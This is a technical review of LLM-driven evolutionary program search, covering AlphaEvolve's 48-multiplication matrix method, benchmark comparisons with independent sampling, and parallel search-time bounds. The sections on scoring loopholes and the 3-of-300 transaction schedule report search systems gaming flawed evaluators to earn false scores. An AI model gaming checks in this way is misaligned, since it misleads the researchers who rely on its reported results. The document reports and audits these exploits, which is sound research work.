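| Length | up to 10–20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Testing one program | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many accelerator chips |
| Programs drawn from the model | millions | thousands |
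| Model | small; larger ones didn't help | stronger models help |
| Prompt | earlier programs | earlier programs, background and feedback |
| Scores | one | several at once |

The drop from millions of programs to thousands matters most when tests are slow. If each program takes an hour to test, a million programs take 114 years on one machine, while five thousand take seven months, or about two days on a hundred machines. It's unclear how much of the drop comes from the new design, because the language models also improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025.

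AlphaEvolve users put special comments at the start and end of each block of code that the system may change. The rest of the program stays fixed and connects these blocks to the evaluator. Besides earlier programs and their scores, the prompt can include equations, research papers and model-written instructions. AlphaEvolve improves these instructions by evolving them in a separate collection.

The model returns edits in a search-and-replace format. Each edit contains an exact copy of the code to be replaced and the new code, so the model can change a few lines of a long file without rewriting it. For short programs, the user can ask for a complete new version instead.

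AlphaEvolve used two models, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* compared a cheap and an expensive model on one of its easier problems. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but its text cost 15 to 30 times less, so running it many times was the least expensive way to beat the published record. The model calls cost only a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that used both kinds, possibly because a weaker model adds variety.

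Each new program first gets a small, quick test and moves on to harder ones only if it does well. If a full test takes ten hours and a one-minute test can weed out 90 of 100 programs, testing all 100 takes about 102 hours of computing instead of 1,000. However, a good program may do badly on the quick test and be discarded.

The program database combines islands with MAP-Elites, a method that sorts programs into kinds and keeps the best of each. Users can also score programs on several measures, which often helps even when only one of them matters. Novikov and colleagues suggest that this is because programs that do well on different measures give the model more varied examples.

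All of these parts run asynchronously. The system doesn't wait for a whole generation of programs to finish before starting the next, so one slow test doesn't leave the other machines idle, though the model may have to work from slightly older results.

### Evolving a program that searches

In the cap set search, each new program built one cap set. AlphaEvolve can instead evolve programs that search for solutions, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* calls "search mode". Each program is given the best solution found so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to look for a better one. Its score is the quality of the best solution it finds in that time.

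Having a slow model write search programs makes much better use of it than having it propose solutions directly. Suppose the task is to find a network with certain properties, and a computer can test 10,000 networks a second. If the model proposes one network per call, a thousand calls give a thousand networks. If it writes a search program in each call instead, each program can test a million networks in 100 seconds, for a total of a billion tests.

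The best kind of search program changes as the solution improves. Early programs make large, rough changes to a poor solution, while later ones make fine adjustments to a nearly perfect one. The final result often comes from a chain of different programs, each starting from the previous one's solution. Using more parallel threads produced good solutions sooner but cost more in total.

Search mode also produces programs that are hard for mathematicians to interpret, and a solution for one size may be little help in finding one for the next. AlphaEvolve therefore has a generalizer mode, in which one program must produce good constructions for many sizes and is scored on its average result. This is harder, but it can reveal a pattern that people can turn into a theorem. The programs generalised better when the model was given earlier solutions only for small sizes, perhaps because fewer examples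 encourage simpler rules.

### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers). The usual method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

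AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices that uses 48 multiplications. Its saving over Strassen's method grows with matrix size, because the entries of a 4×4 matrix can be blocks of a larger one. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the method applies at six levels and uses about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

AlphaEvolve found the matrix multiplication method with 48 multiplications by improving a program that searches for such methods, rather than by writing out the 48 products directly. Each method corresponds to a way of writing a certain three-dimensional table of numbers as a sum of simple terms, with one term for each multiplication. AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that looks for these sums by adjusting numbers step by step to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each version of the program from many random starting points and recorded the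 fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. It also rounded all the numbers to whole or half values, so that a successful result was exact.

Novikov and colleagues show one example of how the program changed over 15 edits. The new version adds random noise to help the search escape dead ends, pulls the numbers towards whole and half values, and penalises very large ones. It also uses a different optimiser and tries a wider range of settings. The starting program already used complex numbers (numbers that include the square root of −1), so that choice apparently came from the researchers.

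According to the white paper, AlphaEvolve was the first to find a recursive method with 48 multiplications for complex matrices, after 56 years without progress. It also reports that methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they don't work recursively on larger matrices. An earlier DeepMind system had reached 47, but only for arithmetic with just 0 and 1.

A more conventional search found a 48-multiplication method for complex matrices before AlphaEvolve did. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) describes this earlier method, which Igor Kaporin published in November 2024, six months before the AlphaEvolve announcement. Kaporin used a numerical technique called nonlinear least squares.

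AlphaEvolve's method turned out to be more useful than Kaporin's because it can be rewritten without complex numbers. Complex arithmetic is slower than ordinary arithmetic, which can cancel the saving. Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, used the symmetries of AlphaEvolve's method to find a change of coordinates that converts it into one that uses only fractions. Moran and colleagues later proved that no such change can remove the complex numbers from Kaporin's method, and that AlphaEvolve's method has no equivalent with only whole numbers.

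Mathematicians have kept improving the algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) describes a variant in which rounding errors grow more slowly with matrix size, but it needs 284 additions and simple scalings instead of 230.

AlphaEvolve lowered the record number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes. For a 3×4 matrix times a 4×7 matrix, for example, the number fell from 66 to 63. It only equalled the old records of 23 for two 3×3 matrices and 93 for two 5×5 matrices. Other researchers then used the new methods as starting points. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) applied a search that moves between valid methods by small changes, and reduced the count for a 2×6 matrix times a 6×7 matrix from 67 to 66.

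### From fifty problems to sixty-seven

The white paper also reports tests of AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems from several branches of mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the matched constructions are probably the best possible, so a tie on those is weak evidence of the method's limits. Outside mathematicians suggested most of the problems that led to discoveries and advised on how to set them up.

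*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, by Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, covers 67 problems, some solved and some open, and reports failures and brief attempts as well as successes. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several.

Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. The four researchers expect that a traditional computer search would take much longer to set up without existing code or prior knowledge, but they didn't time one. The searches could be quick too. One problem is to arrange thin triangles so that they overlap as much as possible and cover little area. For particular numbers of triangles, AlphaEvolve beat a standard construction within one or two hours.

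AlphaEvolve did much worse when asked for a general rule for that problem. Its first programs fell behind the standard construction as the number of triangles grew, and hints to avoid the weak approaches didn't fix this. It made progress only after the researchers gave it the standard construction as a starting point. Its next programs wasted area whenever the number of triangles was just above a power of two, and the researchers needed another prompt to reduce the waste.

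### What a hint can do

Expert advice greatly improved the results of several other experiments, including one on difference bases. A difference base is a set of whole numbers such that every number from 1 to n is the difference between two of them. The aim is to make the square of the set's size, divided by n, as small as possible. The previous record was a set of 128 numbers that covers everything up to 6,166, which gives 128²/6,166 = 2.6571. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat this on its own, but it reached 2.6390 after the researchers supplied code for Singer difference sets, a classical construction.

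The hint in the Nikodym experiment was much smaller. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to use as few points as possible. The grid had q² points, where q was a perfect square. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out a number of points that grew roughly like q·log q. The researchers then told it only that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible. It immediately found sets nearly that good and later matched the known result.

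For q = 10,201, for example, q^(3/2) is about 1,030,000 and q·log q is about 94,000, so the difference is large even if the constants vary. The hint contained no method, but it may have worked by ruling out approaches that could never reach the target. Nobody can give this kind of hint with confidence on an open problem, so tests on solved problems may overstate what the system would do alone.

The researchers also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the particular problem. They drew this from their experience across the project and didn't run a controlled comparison. If it holds generally, short set-up times depend partly on the user's years of earlier training, and the supply of experts may limit how many problems a group can attack at once.

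### Loopholes in the scoring

AlphaEvolve repeatedly exploited flaws in its evaluators. In the project's first problem, the researchers asked for a function and estimated its score by numerical integration, which samples the function at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve eventually proposed highly irregular functions that made the estimate wrong and earned impossibly high scores. The researchers later recommended allowing only step functions with fixed step widths, which leave much less room for such errors.

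Other loopholes arose when evaluators checked a condition at only a few points although it should hold everywhere, or when cheap language models served as judges. A longer search makes these problems worse because it has more chances to find the flaw. The time a discovery takes therefore includes the time needed to design a reliable evaluator, even when the first set-up takes only hours.

The choice of score matters even when there is no loophole. One problem asks for cylinders that all touch each other. Counting the touching pairs gives no credit for pairs that almost touch. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster because it rewarded small improvements.

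### What happened to the records

Some of the first records were soon beaten. In the problem the table calls "flat block", the goal is to find a function that, when combined with itself by an operation called convolution, gives a result as close as possible to a flat block. The score can't exceed 1. In the "low peak" problem, the goal is to make the peak of such a combination as low as possible for a function of fixed area.

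| Problem | Before | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | By late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat block (higher is better) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.961 |
| Low peak (lower is better) | 1.5099 | 1.5053 | 1.5032 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | 593 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380924 |

On the flat block problem, the mathematicians Boyer and Li raised the record to 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, which follow the slope of the score. The AlphaEvolve team then ran its search for longer. Within a few hours the system also arrived at gradient-based methods, and it eventually reached 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps. The first AlphaEvolve record was therefore far from the best possible, though it was the best published at the time.

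The low peak record was harder to beat. AlphaEvolve reached 1.5032 after the researchers told it about a known optimisation technique. The mathematician Damek Davis then tried various other optimisation methods but couldn't improve on that value.

### Constructions and proofs

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for mathematical examples and don't produce proofs of general theorems by themselves. An example usually settles only one side of a question. A cap set with 512 lists proves that the maximum is at least 512, but it can't prove that no larger one exists.

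Proofs are also hard to evolve because a failed proof has no obvious score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving from FunSearch's scope for this reason. A proof with one false step may be nearly correct or beyond repair, whereas a slightly loose packing is close to a good one.

Other systems can supply the missing proof. For Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction of a finite grid, AlphaEvolve found a general construction in three dimensions. Google's reasoning system Deep Think then proved a formula for its size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean so that a computer could check it completely. The construction improved only a minor term in the formula. In four dimensions the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

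### Why successes alone don't explain the method

Each record proves that a better construction exists, but not that finding it required evolutionary search. Kaporin reached 48 multiplications with a numerical method, and Boyer and Li surpassed AlphaEvolve with gradient-based methods. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* itself notes that experts could probably have matched some of the improvements by traditional means. It recommends AlphaEvolve for problems where the right combination of standard ideas exists but nobody has had time to find it, rather than for problems that need deep new insights.

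The difference-base record depended on a model, a search program, a large amount of computation and code from an expert. Its final score doesn't show how much each contributed, or whether a thousand separate attempts with the same code would have done as well. Records also don't show how much time AlphaEvolve saved. It may have saved months on a problem that experts had worked on for decades, and very little on one that few people had tried.

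## Does evolution beat independent sampling at equal cost?

In 2026, several groups compared evolution with simpler methods on the same budget to test how much reusing earlier programs contributes to results like AlphaEvolve's.

The answer depends partly on how the budget is measured, because a method can win on one measure and lose on another. The budget can be the number of programs, the money spent, the hours elapsed, or the number of tokens, the units of text that providers count and charge for.

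### ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve

AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, so outside researchers mostly test open-source systems such as OpenEvolve, a reimplementation of AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve usually picks a parent program from an archive of its best programs, and sometimes from everything it has tried. It also shows the model other programs as inspiration, and uses islands and MAP-Elites to keep the programs varied.

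ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, is designed to get good results from fewer programs. A program is more likely to become a parent if it scores well and has few children. If two programs have equal scores, one with no children is ten times as likely to be picked as one with nine. When new code is more than 95% similar to a program already on the island, a language model judges whether the difference matters, and the system discards the code if it doesn't. ShinkaEvolve also sends more requests to the models that have recently produced the largest improvements.

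In Sakana AI's own test, ShinkaEvolve found a better circle packing than AlphaEvolve's after trying only 150 programs. Sakana AI also tested simpler ways of choosing which program to edit. Always editing the best program worked well at first but soon stalled, and always editing the starting program did worst.

### Twenty dollars per problem

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Every method used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same short prompt, with a budget of $20 per problem. A bias against ShinkaEvolve seems unlikely, since Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed it, and Gideoni did part of the work as an intern there.

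One method was independent sampling from the task description. The other, sequential conditioned sampling, starts with a batch of 20 independent programs. Each prompt for a later batch also includes three programs from the batch before it, with their scores. The method picks these three at random from the programs that ran without errors, regardless of score. After ten batches it starts over.

| Problem | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
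|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low peak (lower is better) | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.522 | 1.505 |
| Flat block (higher) | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Distance ratio of 16 points (lower) | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
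| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher) | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
| 26 circles in a square (higher) | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |

The goal of the Heilbronn problem is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. In the problem on sums and differences, the goal is to find a set of whole numbers with many distinct differences but few distinct sums.

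Across nine problems, ShinkaEvolve beat independent sampling on five, lost on two and tied on two. Against conditioned sampling, which shows the model randomly chosen earlier programs, it won on three, lost on four and tied on two. Showing the model some earlier programs therefore seems to help, but ShinkaEvolve's careful selection did no better than choosing them at random.

The simple methods were also faster. They took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten hours for ShinkaEvolve, because they could run many programs at the same time.

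The main weakness of this comparison is that it includes only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. Results can vary a lot between runs, so a second run could have changed several of the wins and losses. In a separate test with the short prompt, only one of three ShinkaEvolve runs found the best circle packing. Repeats were expensive because running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem.

AlphaEvolve also found far more touching spheres, 593 compared with 438 or fewer for the other methods. Gideoni and colleagues note that models tend to write out an arrangement of spheres directly and, at least at first, don't extend known ones. Building up a solution should help on this problem. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so the gap doesn't show how much evolution contributed.

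OpenEvolve did worse, although it used different models. It failed to run on three of the nine problems and found only 348 spheres. Its circle packing scored 2.541, the same as a simple grid of circles.

### Prompts and problem definitions

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes expert hints, such as placing circles carefully at the corners and edges. With these hints, all three of its runs found the best packing. The same hints lowered the simple methods' scores, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.6359 to 2.621 for conditioned sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. If so, a comparison in which each system uses its own prompt partly measures the prompts.

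Changing the definition of a problem can matter even more. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each of the two is never negative beyond some distance from zero, and the aim is to make the product of these two distances as small as possible. AlphaEvolve's version of the problem allows only functions built from four terms. Within that limit, every method lowered the old bound of 0.3523 to 0.3521.

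Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482. The new definition improved the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as searching under the old one. Narrower definitions made results worse. When circles were limited to a radius of 0.1, all three methods reached a sum of radii of only 2.514.

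People chose the new definition, which none of the search methods could have done. For problems like this one, an expert's time may be better spent on the definition than on the search method.

### Tests outside mathematics

Gideoni and colleagues also used the methods to design scaffolds for answering questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each scaffold could call a small model up to ten times per question. They tested 50 scaffolds from independent sampling and about 60 from ShinkaEvolve, each on 30 questions asked three times.

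The winning scaffolds did much worse on the next year's questions. They also did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. Retesting the winners with ten repeats showed no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling. Both had mostly picked scaffolds that had been lucky in the first test. Retesting the most promising scaffolds on more questions helped independent sampling find a better one, but that scaffold was only about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

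Conditioned sampling beat AIDE, the scaffold that did best in the original MLE-bench tests, on six of ten Kaggle competitions with a limit of 24 hours each. Independent sampling beat it on only two. Programs for these competitions almost never ran at the first attempt, so both simple methods, even independent sampling, needed an extra step in which the model used error messages to repair its code.

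Independent sampling had the opposite result on ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems from programming contests. Gideoni and colleagues used ten of these problems, and with 50 programs per problem, each simple method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. They suggest that ShinkaEvolve may lose time by making small edits instead of writing whole programs, or may follow a poor early idea for too long, which is hard to recover from with only 50 programs.

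### Counting tokens instead of programs

Many published comparisons give evolution and independent sampling the same number of programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, argue that this lets evolution use many more tokens. Evolutionary prompts include earlier programs and get longer as the search goes on. Some systems also make extra model calls to plan the search.

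The researchers analysed the logs of 600 runs with GPT-5 mini. Each of three evolutionary systems ran 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 programs per run. The systems were OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX, which changes its own selection rule during the search. The tasks were circle packing, the Heilbronn problem, scheduling requests to language models (PRISM), planning cheap data transfers (Cloudcast) and scheduling transactions. For comparison, the researchers drew 8,000 independent programs per task.

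An evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. On average, one proposal used as many tokens as about six samples, so independent sampling can make more than 1,100 attempts with the tokens used in a run of 200 proposals.

At equal token cost, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher than independent sampling's on 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system. On one of these 12, sampling was slightly ahead, though within the margin of error. On the other three combinations, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution was 23% to 28% ahead.

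Comparing the methods at equal tokens instead of equal numbers of programs gave sampling six times as many attempts, but reduced evolution's average advantage only from 8.5% to 6.9%. With equal numbers of programs, evolution had been within 5% of sampling on 11 of the 15 combinations. Best-of-n improves slowly at large n, so the extra attempts often add little.

### A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions

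Checking the winning programs made a much larger difference. AdaEvolve's best score on transaction scheduling was initially 5.06 times that of independent sampling, but the program with this score had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the evaluator had accepted it. When Oved and colleagues reran the programs and counted only those that scheduled all 300, AdaEvolve's advantage fell to 2%.

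Such a program won only three of the 120 runs on this task, but one was enough to dominate the comparison, because a search reports its best result. Evolution can also spread an exploit once it has found one. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same false score. Independent sampling can find an exploit too, but later samples don't copy it.

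Two other tasks had similar flaws. The Cloudcast evaluator accepted a false price for a data transfer, and without an extra check, PRISM's would have accepted a program that answered only 2% of requests. The audit took fairly little work because Oved and colleagues re-ran a program only if it would have become the new best, so they re-ran about six programs per run instead of 200.

### Why a 4% advantage can be large

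Oved and colleagues warn that their comparison favours sampling. It stopped when the 8,000 independent programs ran out, after using only about a fifth of the evolutionary data. The last doubling of the independent sample did not improve the result on circle packing and improved results on the other tasks by 0.4% to 3.6%. Evolution was still improving, so its advantage would probably have grown with a larger budget.

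A small percentage difference can also be important. EvoX and AdaEvolve each scored 4% higher than sampling on the circle-packing task. The simple grid of circles is only 3.6% below the best packings, so if the score is proportional to the sum of the radii, a 4% lead is about as large as the whole gap between them, and further sampling had stopped narrowing that gap.

The advantage also depends on the model. Oved and colleagues repeated the mathematical tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other three with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives evolution's advantage at equal token cost across the three systems.

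| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% | – |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% | – |
| Cloudcast | −1% to 5% | – | 53% to 59% |
| Transaction scheduling | 2% to 4% | – | 15% to 25% |
| PRISM | about 0% | – | 6% to 15% |

Evolution clearly beat independent sampling on Cloudcast with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made almost no difference there with GPT-5 mini. Oved and colleagues did not establish why. The finding that evolution adds 5% or less on most tasks holds for one model and shouldn't be applied to others without testing.

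### Always editing the best program

A search can build on earlier programs without an archive, islands or rules for variety. Beck, Ogren and Kobren tested about the simplest version in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026). Their search keeps only the best program so far. In each round, the model writes 64 or 512 edits of that program, and if one of them scores at least as well, it replaces the program for the next round.

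They compared hill sampling with independent edits, which all start from the original program. Both methods made the same number of requests to the same model, and each prompt contained only one program to edit, so their costs were probably closer than in Oved's comparison. Hill sampling did clearly better on circle packing. It also did best on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, though independent edits came fairly close on average. On the problem about sums and differences of sets, all the methods reached the same best score.

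The best circle packing took 14 rounds of 512 edits, or about four and a half hours on eight GPUs. It scored 2.63598, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. On the overlap problem, where lower is better, the search reached 0.380898 after 12 hours, also beating AlphaEvolve's original 0.380923.

Beck and colleagues then tried many additions on the overlap problem, such as keeping several good programs, showing the model varied examples, running separate populations and returning the output of each program. None improved the results significantly, and most made them worse. Each main comparison used only three runs per method, so small benefits could have gone unnoticed.

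The set problem shows a limit of editing a starting program. The starting program searched only whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets span a much wider range, possibly into the millions. Hill sampling reached 96% of AlphaEvolve's score. A separate run with no starting program, a different model and a hint that good sets are widely spread reached 99%. The hint, the different model or both may explain the gain.

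Sakana AI found that this kind of search soon stalls, which seems to contradict these results. The number of edits per round may explain the difference, because a search is less likely to get stuck with 512 attempts to improve a program than with one or a few.

### Thirty ways to run a search

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested the same idea on a larger scale. Their baseline also edits the best program so far. They added parts of OpenEvolve and TTT-Discover to it one at a time, which gave 30 set-ups. They tested these with four models on circle packing, the Heilbronn problem and the flat block problem, using more than 3.1 million model responses. They didn't test independent sampling, so the study compares only ways of reusing programs.

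No set-up was reliably better than the baseline across the 12 combinations of model and problem. The best set-up edited the top program 80% of the time and a random earlier program otherwise. Its advantage looked significant on its own (p = 0.023), but not after correcting for the chance that one of 30 set-ups would do this well by luck (p = 0.68).

The complete OpenEvolve design ranked last. Its best results had only a 3% chance of beating the baseline's on most of the 12 combinations. Each run had between 160 and 1,600 programs, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from islands and archives in much longer searches.

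Tree search did help in some cases, especially on the Heilbronn problem. It treats each program as a branch and divides its attempts between promising branches and ones it has rarely tried. A search that always edits the current best program can miss a better one that would have come from editing a weaker program.

Gupta and colleagues also tried choosing the set-up during the search. They simulated starting 12 runs with different set-ups and keeping the best five after a quarter of the run, the best two at the halfway point and the best one after three quarters. Together, these partial runs add up to five full runs. The average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five runs of the baseline. About seven-eighths of the gain came from the Heilbronn problem, so the method may not help much elsewhere.

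### Searching for proofs

Failed proofs have no obvious score. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) therefore had a cheaper language model rank unfinished proofs by how plausible, clear and new they seemed. Their full system at Google DeepMind evolved these proofs and could call AlphaProof to fill in missing steps. It solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, for a few hundred dollars each.

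The researchers then gave the nine solved problems to a much simpler system, which runs several agents that share nothing with one another. Each agent writes a proof in Lean, reads the error messages and revises its draft, leaving notes for its next attempt. This system also solved all nine, but it cost more on the hardest ones.

The researchers chose problems that the full system had solved, which biased the test in its favour and makes the simple system's result more impressive. But the result doesn't show that the two systems would solve equally many of the 353 problems. Each simple agent also built on its own earlier drafts, so these weren't independent one-off attempts. The test shows that sharing drafts between agents wasn't necessary for these nine proofs, although it may have made the hardest ones cheaper.

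### Where evolution clearly won

Evolution had one clear success in mobile networks. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write programs that divide a 5G cell's capacity among four services. Each service needed a guaranteed speed, but the cell could never meet all four guarantees at once, so the program had to decide which to meet as signal strength changed.

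Each method had ten runs of 64 programs. The researchers tested the winning programs on 200 new simulations and scored them on a scale where a simple fixed rule gets 0% and a program with perfect information about the signals gets 100%.

| Method | Score on new simulations |
|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 16.3% |
| Evolution from scratch | 32.1% |
| Evolution starting from the simple rule | 51.0% |
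| Rule written by an expert | 58.9% |
| Evolution starting from the expert's rule | 64.9% |

Evolution from scratch did about twice as well as independent sampling, though results varied a lot between runs. The comparison used the same number of programs for each method, so sampling would have had more attempts if both had used the same number of tokens. Those extra attempts might not have closed the gap, because sampling's best score rose little after the first few programs. The 51.0% can't be fairly compared with sampling's score, because the simple rule contained information about the network that the prompt left out.

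A smaller test with two services shows why feedback helped. None of 144 independent programs beat a fixed division of the capacity, but evolution found one that did. Many of the independent programs correctly took capacity away from a service when its signal was too weak to meet the guarantee, but none set the threshold for this correctly. Evolution could use the results to adjust the threshold.

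*CodeEvolve* also supports evolution, and its more elaborate forms. On packing 32 circles, the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result, but a simpler evolutionary search and repeated prompting with the starting program did not. In a separate comparison with the same model and number of tests, CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of nine problems, ahead of OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. CodeEvolve's developers conducted these experiments, with only three runs per system. On 26 circles, ShinkaEvolve averaged 2.476, below the simple grid, although it had reached 2.63598 in Gideoni's test with different models. A system's ranking can therefore depend heavily on the model and settings.

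### Tasks that reward building on earlier candidates

Evolution helps most when a model's first programs contain a useful idea but need many adjustments, and the score shows whether each adjustment improved the program. The 5G thresholds fit this description, as does the Heilbronn problem, where a program can keep moving points to enlarge the smallest triangle. Reusing earlier programs helped on the Heilbronn problem in both Gideoni's and Oved's tests.

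Independent sampling is a better choice when the model can often write a very good program in one attempt, because there is little left to improve and sampling gets more attempts for the same money. This probably explains the ties on PRISM with GPT-5 mini and on the uncertainty inequality. As models get better, this may become true of more tasks. Tsoukalas and colleagues see a similar shift towards simple agents in proof search.

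Some problem definitions exclude the best solutions, so more search with either method can't find them. If the starting program takes the wrong approach, editing it may be worse than starting afresh. In Gideoni's test on the set problem, independent sampling reached 1.1237, while ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve both reached only 1.1095.

A group can often find out cheaply which case it has by drawing a few hundred independent programs, checking the winners for exploits and measuring how much the last doubling of the sample improved the best score. If the score has levelled off well below a known target, the results from Beck's and Gupta's groups suggest trying edits to the best program before adding islands or an archive.

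Editing takes longer than independent sampling when many machines are available. The 14 rounds behind Beck's circle packing took about 20 minutes each, and each round needed the result of the one before. Independent sampling could have run the same 7,168 requests in parallel on all available machines and finished much sooner, but probably with a worse packing.

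## More parallel candidates or longer chains of work

More machines could have shortened each of Beck's 14 rounds, but they could not have reduced the number of rounds. Every search that builds on its own results has this limit, which can be calculated with a short formula.

### A lower bound on search time

Suppose a search runs N tests of t hours each on w workers, where a worker is a machine that runs one test at a time. Its best result needs d successive improvements. The workers need at least N·t/w hours to get through all the tests. The chain of improvements needs at least d·t hours, because the search must test each one before it can build on it. Both limits apply, so

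search time ≥ max(N·t/w, d·t).

With 1,000 two-hour tests on 100 workers, the first term is 20 hours. If the best result comes at the end of a chain of 15 improvements, the second term is 30 hours, so the search takes at least that long. Fifteen is the number of changes Google DeepMind reported for its matrix multiplication method. The two terms are equal at N/d workers, about 67 here, and adding workers beyond that doesn't lower the bound.

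A real search takes longer, because most tests don't produce an improvement. Suppose each test has a 1.5% chance of producing the next improvement, so a single worker needs 1,000 tests on average to find all 15. If w workers each test one candidate per round, a round succeeds with probability 1 − 0.985^w, and the whole chain takes 15/(1 − 0.985^w) rounds on average.

| Workers | Lower bound (hours) | Average time in this example (hours) | Tests run |
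|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 214 | 1,070 |
| 50 | 40 | 57 | 1,410 |
| 100 | 30 | 38 | 1,920 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 15,000 |

Going from 100 workers to 1,000 saves about 8 hours but takes almost eight times as many tests. With so many workers, several find an improvement in the same round, and in this example the search can use only one of those improvements.

The other way to save time is to shorten each test, as Novikov and colleagues suggest for slow ones. If ten machines share each two-hour test equally, a test takes 12 minutes and the chain of 15 takes 3 hours. A hundred machines can then run ten tests at a time, but they still need 20 hours for all 1,000, so the total amount of work is the limit again. Splitting a test is easy when it consists of separate pieces, such as runs of a search program from many random starting points. Training a neural network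 is harder to split because each step needs the one before, and a test that waits for bacteria to grow can't be split at all.

### Faster results from more model calls

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* measured this trade-off on an autocorrelation problem from the same family as "low peak" and "flat block", using AlphaEvolve with 2, 5, 10 and 20 parallel threads. The threads build on each other's best constructions, but each makes its own calls to the model. The results are averages of 100 runs with 2 threads, 40 runs with 5 threads, 20 runs with 10 threads and 10 runs with 20 threads.

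Runs with 20 threads consistently beat the published record much sooner than runs with 2 threads, but they used more model calls in total. The researchers call the results noisy and give no speed-up factor, but their description implies that it was less than tenfold. Twenty threads make calls about ten times as fast as two, so a tenfold speed-up would have required about the same number of calls, and the 20-thread runs used more.

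A few parallel workers may cost almost nothing extra. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with four that shared a database of earlier attempts, running each set-up five times on a transaction-scheduling task. The four agents found good schedules sooner, and the two set-ups showed no clear difference at equal spending. This fits the example above, where four workers would need only about 2% more tests than one.

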